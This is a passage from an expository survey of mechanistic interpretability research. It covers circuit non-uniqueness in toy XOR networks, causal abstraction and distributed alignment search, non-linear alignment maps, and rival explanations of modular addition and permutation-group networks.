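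The AND and OR versions still seem to differ in substance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. In a network with just two hidden neurons, which compute p and q, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give p = q = 1, so the hidden layer loses which input was on. If the two neurons compute r and s instead, the hidden layer distinguishes these inputs but can't distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1). The two versions can therefore lead to networks that represent different things, which suggests that they are different algorithms. The three-neuron network happens to retain enough information for both.

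So the number of substantially different explanations is much smaller than the reported counts, but still more than one. As far as the published follow-ups show, nobody has recounted Méloux and colleagues' explanations by such a standard.

### Would stricter criteria leave one winner?

Choosing the sparsest circuit, the one with the fewest neurons or connections, would not necessarily leave a single explanation. It would eliminate most of the 85, because many perfect circuits contain unnecessary parts. But two circuits can have the same number of connections and different wiring, and even a unique sparsest circuit could have many consistent interpretations. It is also unclear why the network would rely on the smallest circuit, since ordinary training rewards correct outputs and doesn't particularly favor computing them with as few connections as possible.

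Training networks to be sparse has so far done little to make their explanations unique. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that methods that induce sparsity correlate only weakly with uniqueness. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a language model subgraph that has only three connections, none of them individually indispensable.

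"Smallest" also depends on how well a circuit has to perform. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks trained to perfect accuracy on running parity, which extends XOR to sequences by tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd. It measures circuit size by finding the smallest set of hidden units for which interchange interventions succeed more than 90% of the time. This set has two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A network can also cross the 90% cutoff during training, which changes the measured size of its circuit but not its accuracy. These comparisons are between networks, so a single network could still have a unique smallest set, but they show that the set's size depends partly on the threshold.

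A better criterion would require an explanation to account for what it leaves out. A series of posts on a small XOR network tries this, starting with two circuits, numbered 34 and 44, that match the full network's outputs equally well. *Poking and Editing the Circuits* changes the activations of neurons inside each circuit and finds that circuit 34 predicts the full network's response slightly better. But for both circuits, pushing the excluded neurons to extreme values changes the network's output, even though those neurons are supposed not to matter.

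The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, patches activations between a normal run and a disrupted one. Two of its tests patch the circuit itself. The sufficiency test checks whether normal values in the circuit restore the behaviour in a disrupted run, and the necessity test checks whether disrupted values there break it in a normal run. Several circuits score perfectly on both.

The other two tests change values outside the circuit. The completeness test puts normal values into the excluded part of a disrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the circuit has left something out. The independence test puts disrupted values into the excluded part of a normal run and checks that the behaviour survives. Only circuit 34 has the highest score on both tests.

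This is good evidence that some of the underdetermination came from weak tests. The evidence is incomplete because circuit 34 specifies only a set of neurons, and several ways of connecting them have identical scores. Some of these variants are not contained in any of the others, so one can't simply take the smallest. The experiment also covers only one tiny network with four inputs. But a disagreement about how to connect the same neurons is much smaller than the original one, and it would be worth repeating the tests on all 85 circuits of Méloux and colleagues.

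Requiring completeness and independence doesn't settle the choice between the AND and OR versions in the hand-built network, because both use all three hidden neurons and leave nothing out. Restricting the alignment map to single neurons would rule out both versions, because r, s and p are mixtures of neurons. Allowing more flexible maps makes the ambiguity worse, as later proofs show.

### Are toy networks representative?

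A network with a handful of neurons might be a special case. Perhaps large models trained on rich data have fewer valid explanations, as the result for several functions would suggest. But they also have vastly more components, and the number of explanations grew quickly with network size in the experiments.

Work on language models has also found multiple circuits for the same behavior. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports two subgraphs of a language model that overlap by only 4.1% but both complete John-and-Mary sentences with perfect accuracy. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds alternative circuits among small groups of neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces part of the instability to the importance scores that search methods assign to connections. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, these scores vary between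 inputs even when researchers compute them exactly. However, the paper treats all connections as equally important and notes that a stable core might exist despite the variation.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found such a core. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. They drew the words and word fragments from four bands of frequency in the training text and added a control condition with mixed frequencies. They ran three searches per condition on each of five models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

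The circuits differed between bands and between repeated searches in the same band. Yet connections the search selected in only one band also improved performance in the others. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters, and swapping internal activations between bands indicated that they were interchangeable. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search method samples from a class of equally good subgraphs, and that a difference in structure does not by itself show a difference in mechanism.

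To check that their tests could find a real difference, they also trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. The tests detected the difference. However, they cannot detect differences between features inside a component. The AND and OR versions use the same neurons in different combinations, so both could still fit a circuit that the tests treat as a single mechanism.

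*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also measures what alternative circuits do but finds, less reassuringly, that they are not functionally interchangeable. The two results need not conflict, since Makou and colleagues varied the frequency of the inputs while *Explanation Multiplicity* varied defensible choices of analysis. Together, they make the doubt about toy networks look weak for circuits. It is harder to say whether large models also have several substantially different algorithms, because nobody can enumerate the candidates.

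### Settling for a useful explanation

Méloux and colleagues suggest three responses to their results. Researchers could adopt stricter or more varied criteria, accept that multiple valid theories may coexist, or stop expecting a unique explanation when they only want to predict or control a network. They think non-uniqueness remains a problem if the aim is understanding. In a later paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and co-authors argue that researchers should treat interpretability claims as statistical and causal inferences, because more than one explanation can fit the same record of a network's computations.

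Usefulness can distinguish the OR and AND versions of the hand-built network, because each permits an edit that the other doesn't. Suppose an engineer wants the network to respond to B alone but no longer to A alone. In the OR version, fixing r at 0 changes the output to "B and not A". No edit to p and q in the AND version can do this, because each variable has the same value for A alone as for B alone. If the engineer instead wants to turn XOR into an ordinary "or", fixing q at 1 does this in the AND version. No edit to r and s will work, since both variables are 0 on (0, 0) and on (1, 1).

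Each version is therefore the right one for a particular edit, so we can choose between them once we know which edit we want to make. But that answers a different question from which of the two algorithms the network "really" runs. An engineer could know which variable to change for each purpose and still not know which algorithm that is, and for this network there may be no fact about which one it runs.

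## When any algorithm can be mapped onto a network

The AND and OR versions of XOR both passed every interchange intervention in the three-neuron network, even though their alignment maps only added and subtracted neurons. More flexible maps allow many more pairings between activations and variables, and with enough flexibility, the pairing may depend more on the map than on the network.

The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction, the relation in which a simple algorithm and a network respond alike to matching interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect it to the old philosophical problem of when a physical system runs a program. An early proposal was that it does if one can map the system's states to the program's so that the two sequences correspond. In what are called "triviality arguments", critics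 replied that if any map is allowed, almost any complicated object runs almost any program. Under causal abstraction, the map must also correctly predict what would happen if someone changed one of the parts.

### Intervening on the network and on the algorithm

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that compares two pairs of binary inputs. The variable B₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂, B₂ is 1 if x₃ = x₄, and the output C is 1 if B₁ = B₂. In a network for the same task, one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The two activations are equal only if x₁ = x₂, so B₁ can correspond to whether they are equal. A second pair of neurons does the same for B₂. The output neuron is zero when C should be 1 and positive otherwise.

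On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), B₁ is 0, B₂ is 1 and C is 0. An experimenter who wants to know what happens if B₁ becomes 1 can find out in two ways:

1. Intervene, then map. The experimenter sets the first pair of neurons to (0, 0) and runs the rest of the network. The output neuron goes to zero, which translates to C = 1.
2. Map, then intervene. The experimenter translates the change into "set B₁ to 1" and runs the algorithm. Both variables are now 1, so C = 1.

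The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two routes agree for every intervention i in a chosen set:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network and H is the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω does the same for interventions. Experimenters usually test only interchange interventions and report the IIA.

### How distributed alignment search learns a map

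In this example, each variable has its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for variables that are spread over many neurons. DAS applies a rotation Q to a layer's activation h to get new coordinates, z = Qh, and assigns some of these coordinates to each variable.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and Q turns the axes by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate is proportional to the sum of the two activations and the other to their difference. The base run, which the experimenter will change, has activations (3, 1). The source run, which supplies the new value, has (5, 1). Copying the sum from the source and keeping the difference from the base gives (4, 2). Swapping individual neurons between these two runs could not produce this result.

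DAS finds the rotation by training:

1. The experimenter decides how many coordinates each variable gets and starts from an arbitrary rotation.
2. For a given base and source, the program rotates both activations, copies the variable's coordinates from source to base, rotates back and finishes the base run.
3. It makes the matching swap in the algorithm, which supplies the target output.
4. Gradient descent adjusts Q so that the network becomes more likely to give this output. The network's own weights stay fixed.

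The experimenter then measures IIA on swaps held out from training. The original method required a manual search for the number of coordinates, but a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number too.

*Finding Alignments* reported perfect alignments for equality and for lexical entailment, where one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". The entailment representation divided further into representations of the individual words, but the equality representation did not. So even a perfect alignment doesn't show that a unit is indivisible.

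The target in step 3 comes from the algorithm, so DAS searches for any map that makes the network behave as the algorithm predicts. Rotations are limited in how they can do this because they only mix coordinates in fixed proportions.

### The theorem and its proof

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if it can be any invertible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

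- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable a coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
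- The network solves the task.

The second assumption may look strong, but Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, satisfy it with probability 1 when their weights are random. (The proof ignores rounding.)

The first stage of the map in the main proof gives every activation a different number on every coordinate, which is possible because there are far more real numbers than inputs. Each coordinate then identifies the input by itself, like a serial number, so the second stage can use it to look up the value of any variable of the algorithm.

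The second stage deals with swaps. After a swap, the variable's coordinate carries the serial number of the source, while the spare coordinates carry that of the base. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map back to activations is not yet defined for it. The proof maps it back to an unused activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer for this base and source. An unused one is always available, because uncountably many activations produce each output and there are only countably many swaps.

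In the equality task, suppose the base has B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, and the source has B₁ = 1. After the swap, the algorithm's answer is 1, and the map returns some activation from which the network outputs 1. The comparison of B₁ with B₂ happened when someone constructed the map. The network only computed the output from that activation, as it would have for any other algorithm. A perfect IIA under such a map shows that the network retains its input and can produce every output, both of which the theorem already assumed.

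### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps, using neural networks that are invertible by design. They first tried an equality task in which each of the four items is a list of four numbers, on a network with three hidden layers and over 99% accuracy. The IIA of the algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially in the third layer with rotations, but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The most complex maps also reached more than 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

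The exception was an algorithm that stores the first item unchanged and does all the comparing afterwards. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. When the non-linear map was trained on 1.28 million examples, it didn't exceed 55% even on those examples. With only 1,000, it fitted them more than 99% of the time. The proof shows that a map exists for this algorithm too, but Sutter and colleagues did not manage to train one. They infer that their map was too small for the complicated function that the proof describes.

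The language model experiments used the John-and-Mary task. The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the giver is the person named first. If so, the algorithm outputs the second name, and otherwise the first. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA both before training and throughout it.

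The theorem doesn't cover these results, because a random network violates its fifth assumption, but they are more damaging in practice. A model that can't complete the sentences can't be running an algorithm that completes them, so the high score must come from the map. IIA measures only the outputs after a swap, and the map can make even a random network produce the right name.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

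Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had raised a related objection to linear maps in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They argued that patching a subspace can change the output as if a feature had changed, but do so through a "dormant parallel pathway".

An example with two directions, u and v, shows how. Suppose u is +1 or −1 depending on the feature, but later layers don't use it. Later layers do respond to v, but v is 0 on every ordinary input. In (u, v) coordinates, the base is at (−1, 0) and the source at (1, 0). Patching along the diagonal, the direction halfway between u and v, moves the base to (0, 1), and the nonzero v changes the output. With base and source reversed, v becomes −1 and the output changes the other way. The diagonal therefore looks like the place where the network stores and uses the feature, even though u has no effect on the output and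 v is normally 0.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions Makelov and colleagues had seen in practice to the way that team trained and evaluated its patches. Makelov and colleagues had not rejected subspace patching itself, and had examined what further evidence would show that a patched subspace is faithful.

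Part of the disagreement is about what a successful patch is evidence for. In the example, the patch controls the output, but it doesn't show that v has any role on ordinary inputs.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in which neither direction is dormant in this sense. They imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can combine the two, so that swapping in a value from a sentence about a woman pushes the verb towards "are". The test then suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb's number, although the new neuron affects nothing. They report that DAS, using maps slightly more flexible than rotations, also finds such spurious features in trained models,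 for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

### Simpler maps, new inputs and explicit assumptions

One remedy is to limit the map's complexity. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only after full training, and their IIA roughly tracked the model's performance. Non-linear maps with one or two layers also became sufficient during training. The simplest map that works may therefore be more informative than the IIA of a powerful one, because it indicates how much of the computation the network itself performs.

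But Sutter and colleagues found no principled place to set the limit. Researchers had already had this debate about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A sufficiently powerful probe can compute the property by itself. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise and weighing its accuracy against its complexity, among other solutions, but the debate ended without agreement.

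Testing on new inputs is more promising, since a lookup table is useless for entries it doesn't contain. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used only new names in the test, the non-linear map no longer worked on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still had a perfect IIA, and the linear map did reasonably well too. This result is the paper's best evidence that an alignment can depend on something the network has learned. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that questions about implementation are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction.

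Testing on new inputs rules out the random network, but it may not rule out a rival algorithm for a trained network. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as new. Here, switching between new sentences and new names reversed the conclusion about the random network.

Causal representation learning offers a different reply. It studies the assumptions under which data and interventions determine the hidden variables behind them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects this work to interpretability and places interpretability methods on the "causal ladder", which ranks questions about correlation lowest, then questions about intervention, then questions about what would have happened in a particular case. This helps prevent overstatement, because a successful swap shows the effect of an intervention but may not show how the network reached its original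 output. The causal approach still needs assumptions about how networks store information, but it makes them explicit enough to dispute.

### Do linear maps find the structure or assume it?

Causal abstraction alone can't determine which variables to use. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction still holds when the same network is described in new variables, as long as the change of variables is invertible. Geiger and colleagues give an example with the equality algorithm, which can use D₁ and D₂ in place of B₁ and B₂, where D₁ equals B₁ and D₂ is the output. This loses no information, because B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂. But changing a single variable has different effects in the two descriptions. Changing B₁ alone reverses the output, while changing D₁ alone leaves the output the same and is equivalent to changing B₁ and B₂ together.

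Requiring the map to be linear can distinguish between these descriptions. If a layer stores B₁ and B₂ along two perpendicular directions and has no other information about them, no direction stores D₂, so a linear map fits the first description but not the second. In a later layer that stores the final answer along a direction, the second might fit better. A linear map therefore detects which variables a layer stores as directions. Choosing a description this way assumes that these are the variables the network computes with. There is some reason to believe this, since each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, which measures the activations along one direction. But a network can also use information that it stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found such information, for example about syntax.

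Sutter and colleagues also tested maps on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task combines three comparisons, P, Q and R, and has two equivalent formulas:

- (P and Q) or (Q and R)
- Q and (P or R)

They trained one network to use the top formula and another to use the bottom one. From the second layer on, linear maps gave the correct formula an essentially perfect IIA in both networks. The wrong formula scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both formulas scored almost perfectly in both networks on swaps not used to train the maps.

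This shows that linear maps can distinguish rival algorithms where non-linear ones can't. But the training had forced each network to store the formula's variables in separate sets of neurons, which guaranteed that a linear map would fit. Ordinary training doesn't do this. The XOR network also showed that more than one algorithm can fit a network even when only linear maps are allowed.

The results were less clear for networks trained in the ordinary way on the same task. In the last two layers, the top formula's linear score rose at first and then fell to near 50%. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the networks may have started with a simple encoding of the formula's variables and moved to a non-linear one. The networks may instead have stopped using the formula. A low linear score fits both explanations. The non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly throughout, but they would have done so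 in either case.

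## Modular addition: rival accounts of a network small enough to check

In the XOR and equality tasks, several explanations of the same network passed the usual tests. Since 2023, several teams have analyzed small networks trained on modular addition and related tasks. Their accounts conflicted at first, but later work mostly showed that one account was better or that both were true of the same neurons. Modular addition is therefore the strongest case so far for a single correct account.

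Adding a and b modulo p means dividing a + b by p and keeping the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, for example, four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for around 10,000 passes through the data before rising to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Memorising the training pairs wouldn't have let the network answer new ones, so its weights must contain some general method.

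### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns numbers into angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 360° × k/p. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

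On a clock face, p = 12 and k = 1, so each hour spans 30°. The sum 10 + 4 works as follows:

1. The number 10 becomes 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. The number 4 becomes 120°, with cosine −0.5 and sine 0.87.
2. The identities give a cosine of about 0.5 and a sine of about 0.87 for the sum. These belong to the angle 60°, which is the position of 2.
3. The score of c is cos(60° − 30°c). This is 1 for c = 2, 0.87 for c = 1 and c = 3, and −1 for c = 8.

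The neighbours of the correct answer score almost as high as it does, and the gap shrinks as p grows. Adding a second frequency widens the gap. At k = 5, each hour is a turn of 150°, so the neighbours score −0.87. The scores for the two frequencies sum to 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other.

The trained network used five frequencies. Sums of the predicted cosines explained 95% of the variance in its output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform significantly worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. It would be surprising if removing the supposed noise improved the network by accident, whereas a flexible formula might fit the scores well even if the account were wrong.

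Nanda and colleagues had worked out their account from the finished network, but they could also use it to study training. They tracked the five frequencies in earlier versions of the network and found that the circuit formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400. Accuracy on new pairs jumped later, as the network lost its memorised answers.

### How can a ReLU layer multiply?

The identities require multiplication, but a ReLU neuron cannot multiply one input by another. Attention can do some of the multiplying, because it scales one quantity by another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a layer of 512 ReLU neurons, does the rest. Nanda and colleagues ran this layer on every possible input and confirmed that it produced the right products, but they did not explain how the neurons produced them. A complete table of outputs is also a correct description. Possible features range from memorised cases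 to computational primitives, and the table is at the memorised end.

One of the researchers later guessed, after studying other toy networks, that the layer multiplies by way of squares:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

For example, 3 × 2 = 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. ReLU neurons can approximate each square with a series of straight segments. The guess showed how such a layer could multiply, without establishing that this one did. A more detailed analysis of a related kind of network found that it did not multiply its inputs.

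### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with p = 59. Some were standard transformers, while others had constant attention, which moves a fixed share of information from each position whatever the input. The standard network they examined used the algorithm above, which they call the clock. The one with constant attention used a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

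Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. The pizza algorithm then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On the clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 30°, on the rim. The midpoint of 0 and 2 is also at 30°, slightly inside the rim, and the midpoint of 5 and 9 is on the opposite side, at 210°. All three pairs add up to 2, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every sum has its own line, and the area around each line forms a pair of opposite pizza slices. Doubling the angle turns both 30° and 210° into 60°, the position of 2. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

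The pizza algorithm cannot distinguish between possible answers when the two inputs are opposite each other on the clock face, as 10 and 4 are. Their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. In general, the pizza's score for c is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is zero for 10 and 4.

This gave Zhong and colleagues several ways to tell the algorithms apart:

- They measured how a small change to either input's embedding affects an output score. The pizza uses only the midpoint, so the same change has the same effect on either input. The clock multiplies the inputs, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The two effects had a similarity of 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one.
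- They checked whether the score of the correct answer depends on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. It did in the constant-attention network, but much less in the standard one.
- They restricted the embeddings to a single circle. The constant-attention network's accuracy then dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With one circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula for 75%.

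The tests worked because the two accounts make different predictions about things other than the right answer.

Zhong and colleagues also mixed learned and constant attention in different proportions. The networks shifted fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention rose, and some may have used one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. Such a hybrid would still have a single correct account, which would include both algorithms. A more serious limitation is that only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task passed the strict test for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left detailed analysis of these for later.

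### A layer that approximates an integral

In the pizza network, the MLP doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues verified this by checking every input, as Nanda and colleagues had done for multiplication. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained how the layer does the doubling.

They described each neuron's weights at its main frequency by two phases, which specify how far the wave is shifted at the neuron's input and at its output. The output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, and the input phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. The guess about squares gives no particular reason to expect this pattern. But it is what one would expect if the neurons approximate the integral

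∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ goes once around the circle. Each neuron supplies the area of one rectangle under the curve, at its own value of φ, and the next layer adds the areas. For 1 + 1 on the clock face, twelve evenly spaced neurons would give the answer 2 a score of 0.72, compared with ⅔ for the exact integral. More neurons give a better approximation.

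Yip and colleagues tested whether the account made the layer quicker to check. If checking still required running every input, the explanation would have compressed nothing. Their explanation let them compute a limit on the error for all inputs from the weights alone, in time proportional to the number of parameters. The actual error was 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the guaranteed limit was 48% to 70%. A limit below 100% rules out something, so the explanation passes, but the large gap between the limit and the actual error means that it leaves out some of what keeps the error low. They also trained networks from 150 other random starting points, and most showed the same pattern.

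The account also explains why the clock formula fitted the complete output scores of Yip and colleagues' pizza network better than the pizza formula did (98% of the variance compared with 86%). The neurons also respond weakly at double their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)). For 10 and 4, where the main pizza score is zero, −cos(w(a − b)) is 1, so the extra term supports the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues had found the same correction in the embeddings and called it an "accompanying pizza". A network can therefore use the pizza mechanism and still produce clock-like outputs, so someone who compared only the output formulas would have misclassified this one.

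All of this concerns networks with constant attention. It doesn't show that the MLP in Nanda and colleagues' original network computes an integral, and nobody has tested the guess about squares in a comparable way in that network.

### Permutations: matrices or cosets?

Modular addition combines elements of a group, a set whose elements can be combined and undone. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and combining two of them means doing one after the other. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses this task, points out that the test pairs are new combinations of elements seen in training, so a network can generalise only by learning the rule for combining them.

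Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that networks use to combine elements of any finite group. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The network looks up the matrices of a and b and multiplies them. It then scores each possible answer c by multiplying the product by the matrix of c's inverse and adding up the diagonal entries. The sum is largest when c is correct, because the result is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm is the clock.

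In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, two irreducible representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Using only this part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%. Which representations a network used varied with its random starting point.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and concluded instead that the neurons compute which cosets the answer belongs to. A coset is a subgroup shifted by one of the group's elements. For example, the permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, and those that send 1 to 5 form one of its cosets.

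In their example, a neuron tests whether two permutations together send 1 to 5. The first permutation sends 1 to some object, and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 if that object is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The second permutation sends some object to 5, and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for the same five objects. The total is zero exactly when both objects are the same, which means the two permutations together send 1 to 5. The ReLU passes on only positive totals, so another neuron with the signs reversed has to detect the negative ones. Enough such neurons, for different pairs of objects, completely identify the product of the two permutations.

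Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions, as Chughtai and colleagues had done with ablations. The two teams used the same setup but seemed to have found different algorithms.

### Explanations as proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons but missed how they fit together. The irreducible representations permute the vectors within small sets stored in the weights. In the simplest case for S₅, the set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and rearranging the five objects that S₅ permutes rearranges the vectors in the same way. A circuit has neurons for every pair of vectors in its set.

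Both earlier observations follow from this. The neurons are built from one irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. They are also constant on cosets, because all the permutations in a coset send a given vector to the same place. Wu and colleagues also proved that if a neuron's response to a single input has both properties, it must come from such a set of vectors.

Their account also explained a puzzling earlier finding, that networks learn one of two four-dimensional representations of S₅ much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the more common representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. More generally, networks more often learn representations whose smallest set is smaller, while ranking representations by dimension does not match how often networks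 learn them.

To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network:

1. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network's score for the correct answer beats its best wrong score.
3. It calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
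4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

For example, if the margin is 5 and the difference is at most 3, no wrong answer can win. The result is valid even if the explanation is false, because a bad explanation only lowers the guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes a trade-off between how close the guarantee is to the true accuracy and how quickly the proof can be computed. Running the network on every input gives a perfect guarantee but uses no explanation.

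Wu and colleagues applied three such programs to 100 networks trained on S₅.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Permuted sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for roughly half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. Many of the networks where it failed differed from the explanation in ways that Wu and colleagues could identify, such as missing pairs of vectors. Among the 55% of networks without these known differences, the guarantee averaged 91.7%. The researchers could therefore also use the proofs to find networks they did not yet understand.

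The score of zero is weaker evidence against cosets than it looks, because the coset account leaves many weights unspecified and the program has to assume the worst about them. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They also don't separately score Chughtai and colleagues' account, which treats the ReLU step as a black box. They do say, however, that they couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

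A high guarantee is much better evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and got results in the same direction as before.

### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks follow a common template. It generalises the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to split a problem modulo 12 into one modulo 3 and one modulo 4. For example, 10 + 4 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 2, so the answer modulo 12 is 2.

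A prime number such as 59 can't be broken up like this. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace the lists with approximate cosets, groups of numbers that are close together on the circle for a given frequency. First-layer neurons are active on approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the network identifies the answer by combining several frequencies. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus. They confirmed this for clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention, over a wide range of moduli.

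The successful prediction is good evidence for the template, but it doesn't make the clock and the pizza the same algorithm in every sense. McCracken and colleagues compare the template to a search procedure that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue. Whether we count the two implementations as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we include. Either way, the clock and pizza networks respond differently to the same small change in an embedding.

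Clock and pizza are different mechanisms, usually in different networks, so they are compatible with the idea that each network has one correct account. The matrix and coset accounts are both true but partial descriptions of the same neurons. McCracken and colleagues treat the coset result as a refutation of Chughtai and colleagues, which seems too strong given what Wu and colleagues found. Neither pair resembles the two readings of the three-neuron XOR network, which passed the same tests but disagreed about the intermediate steps.

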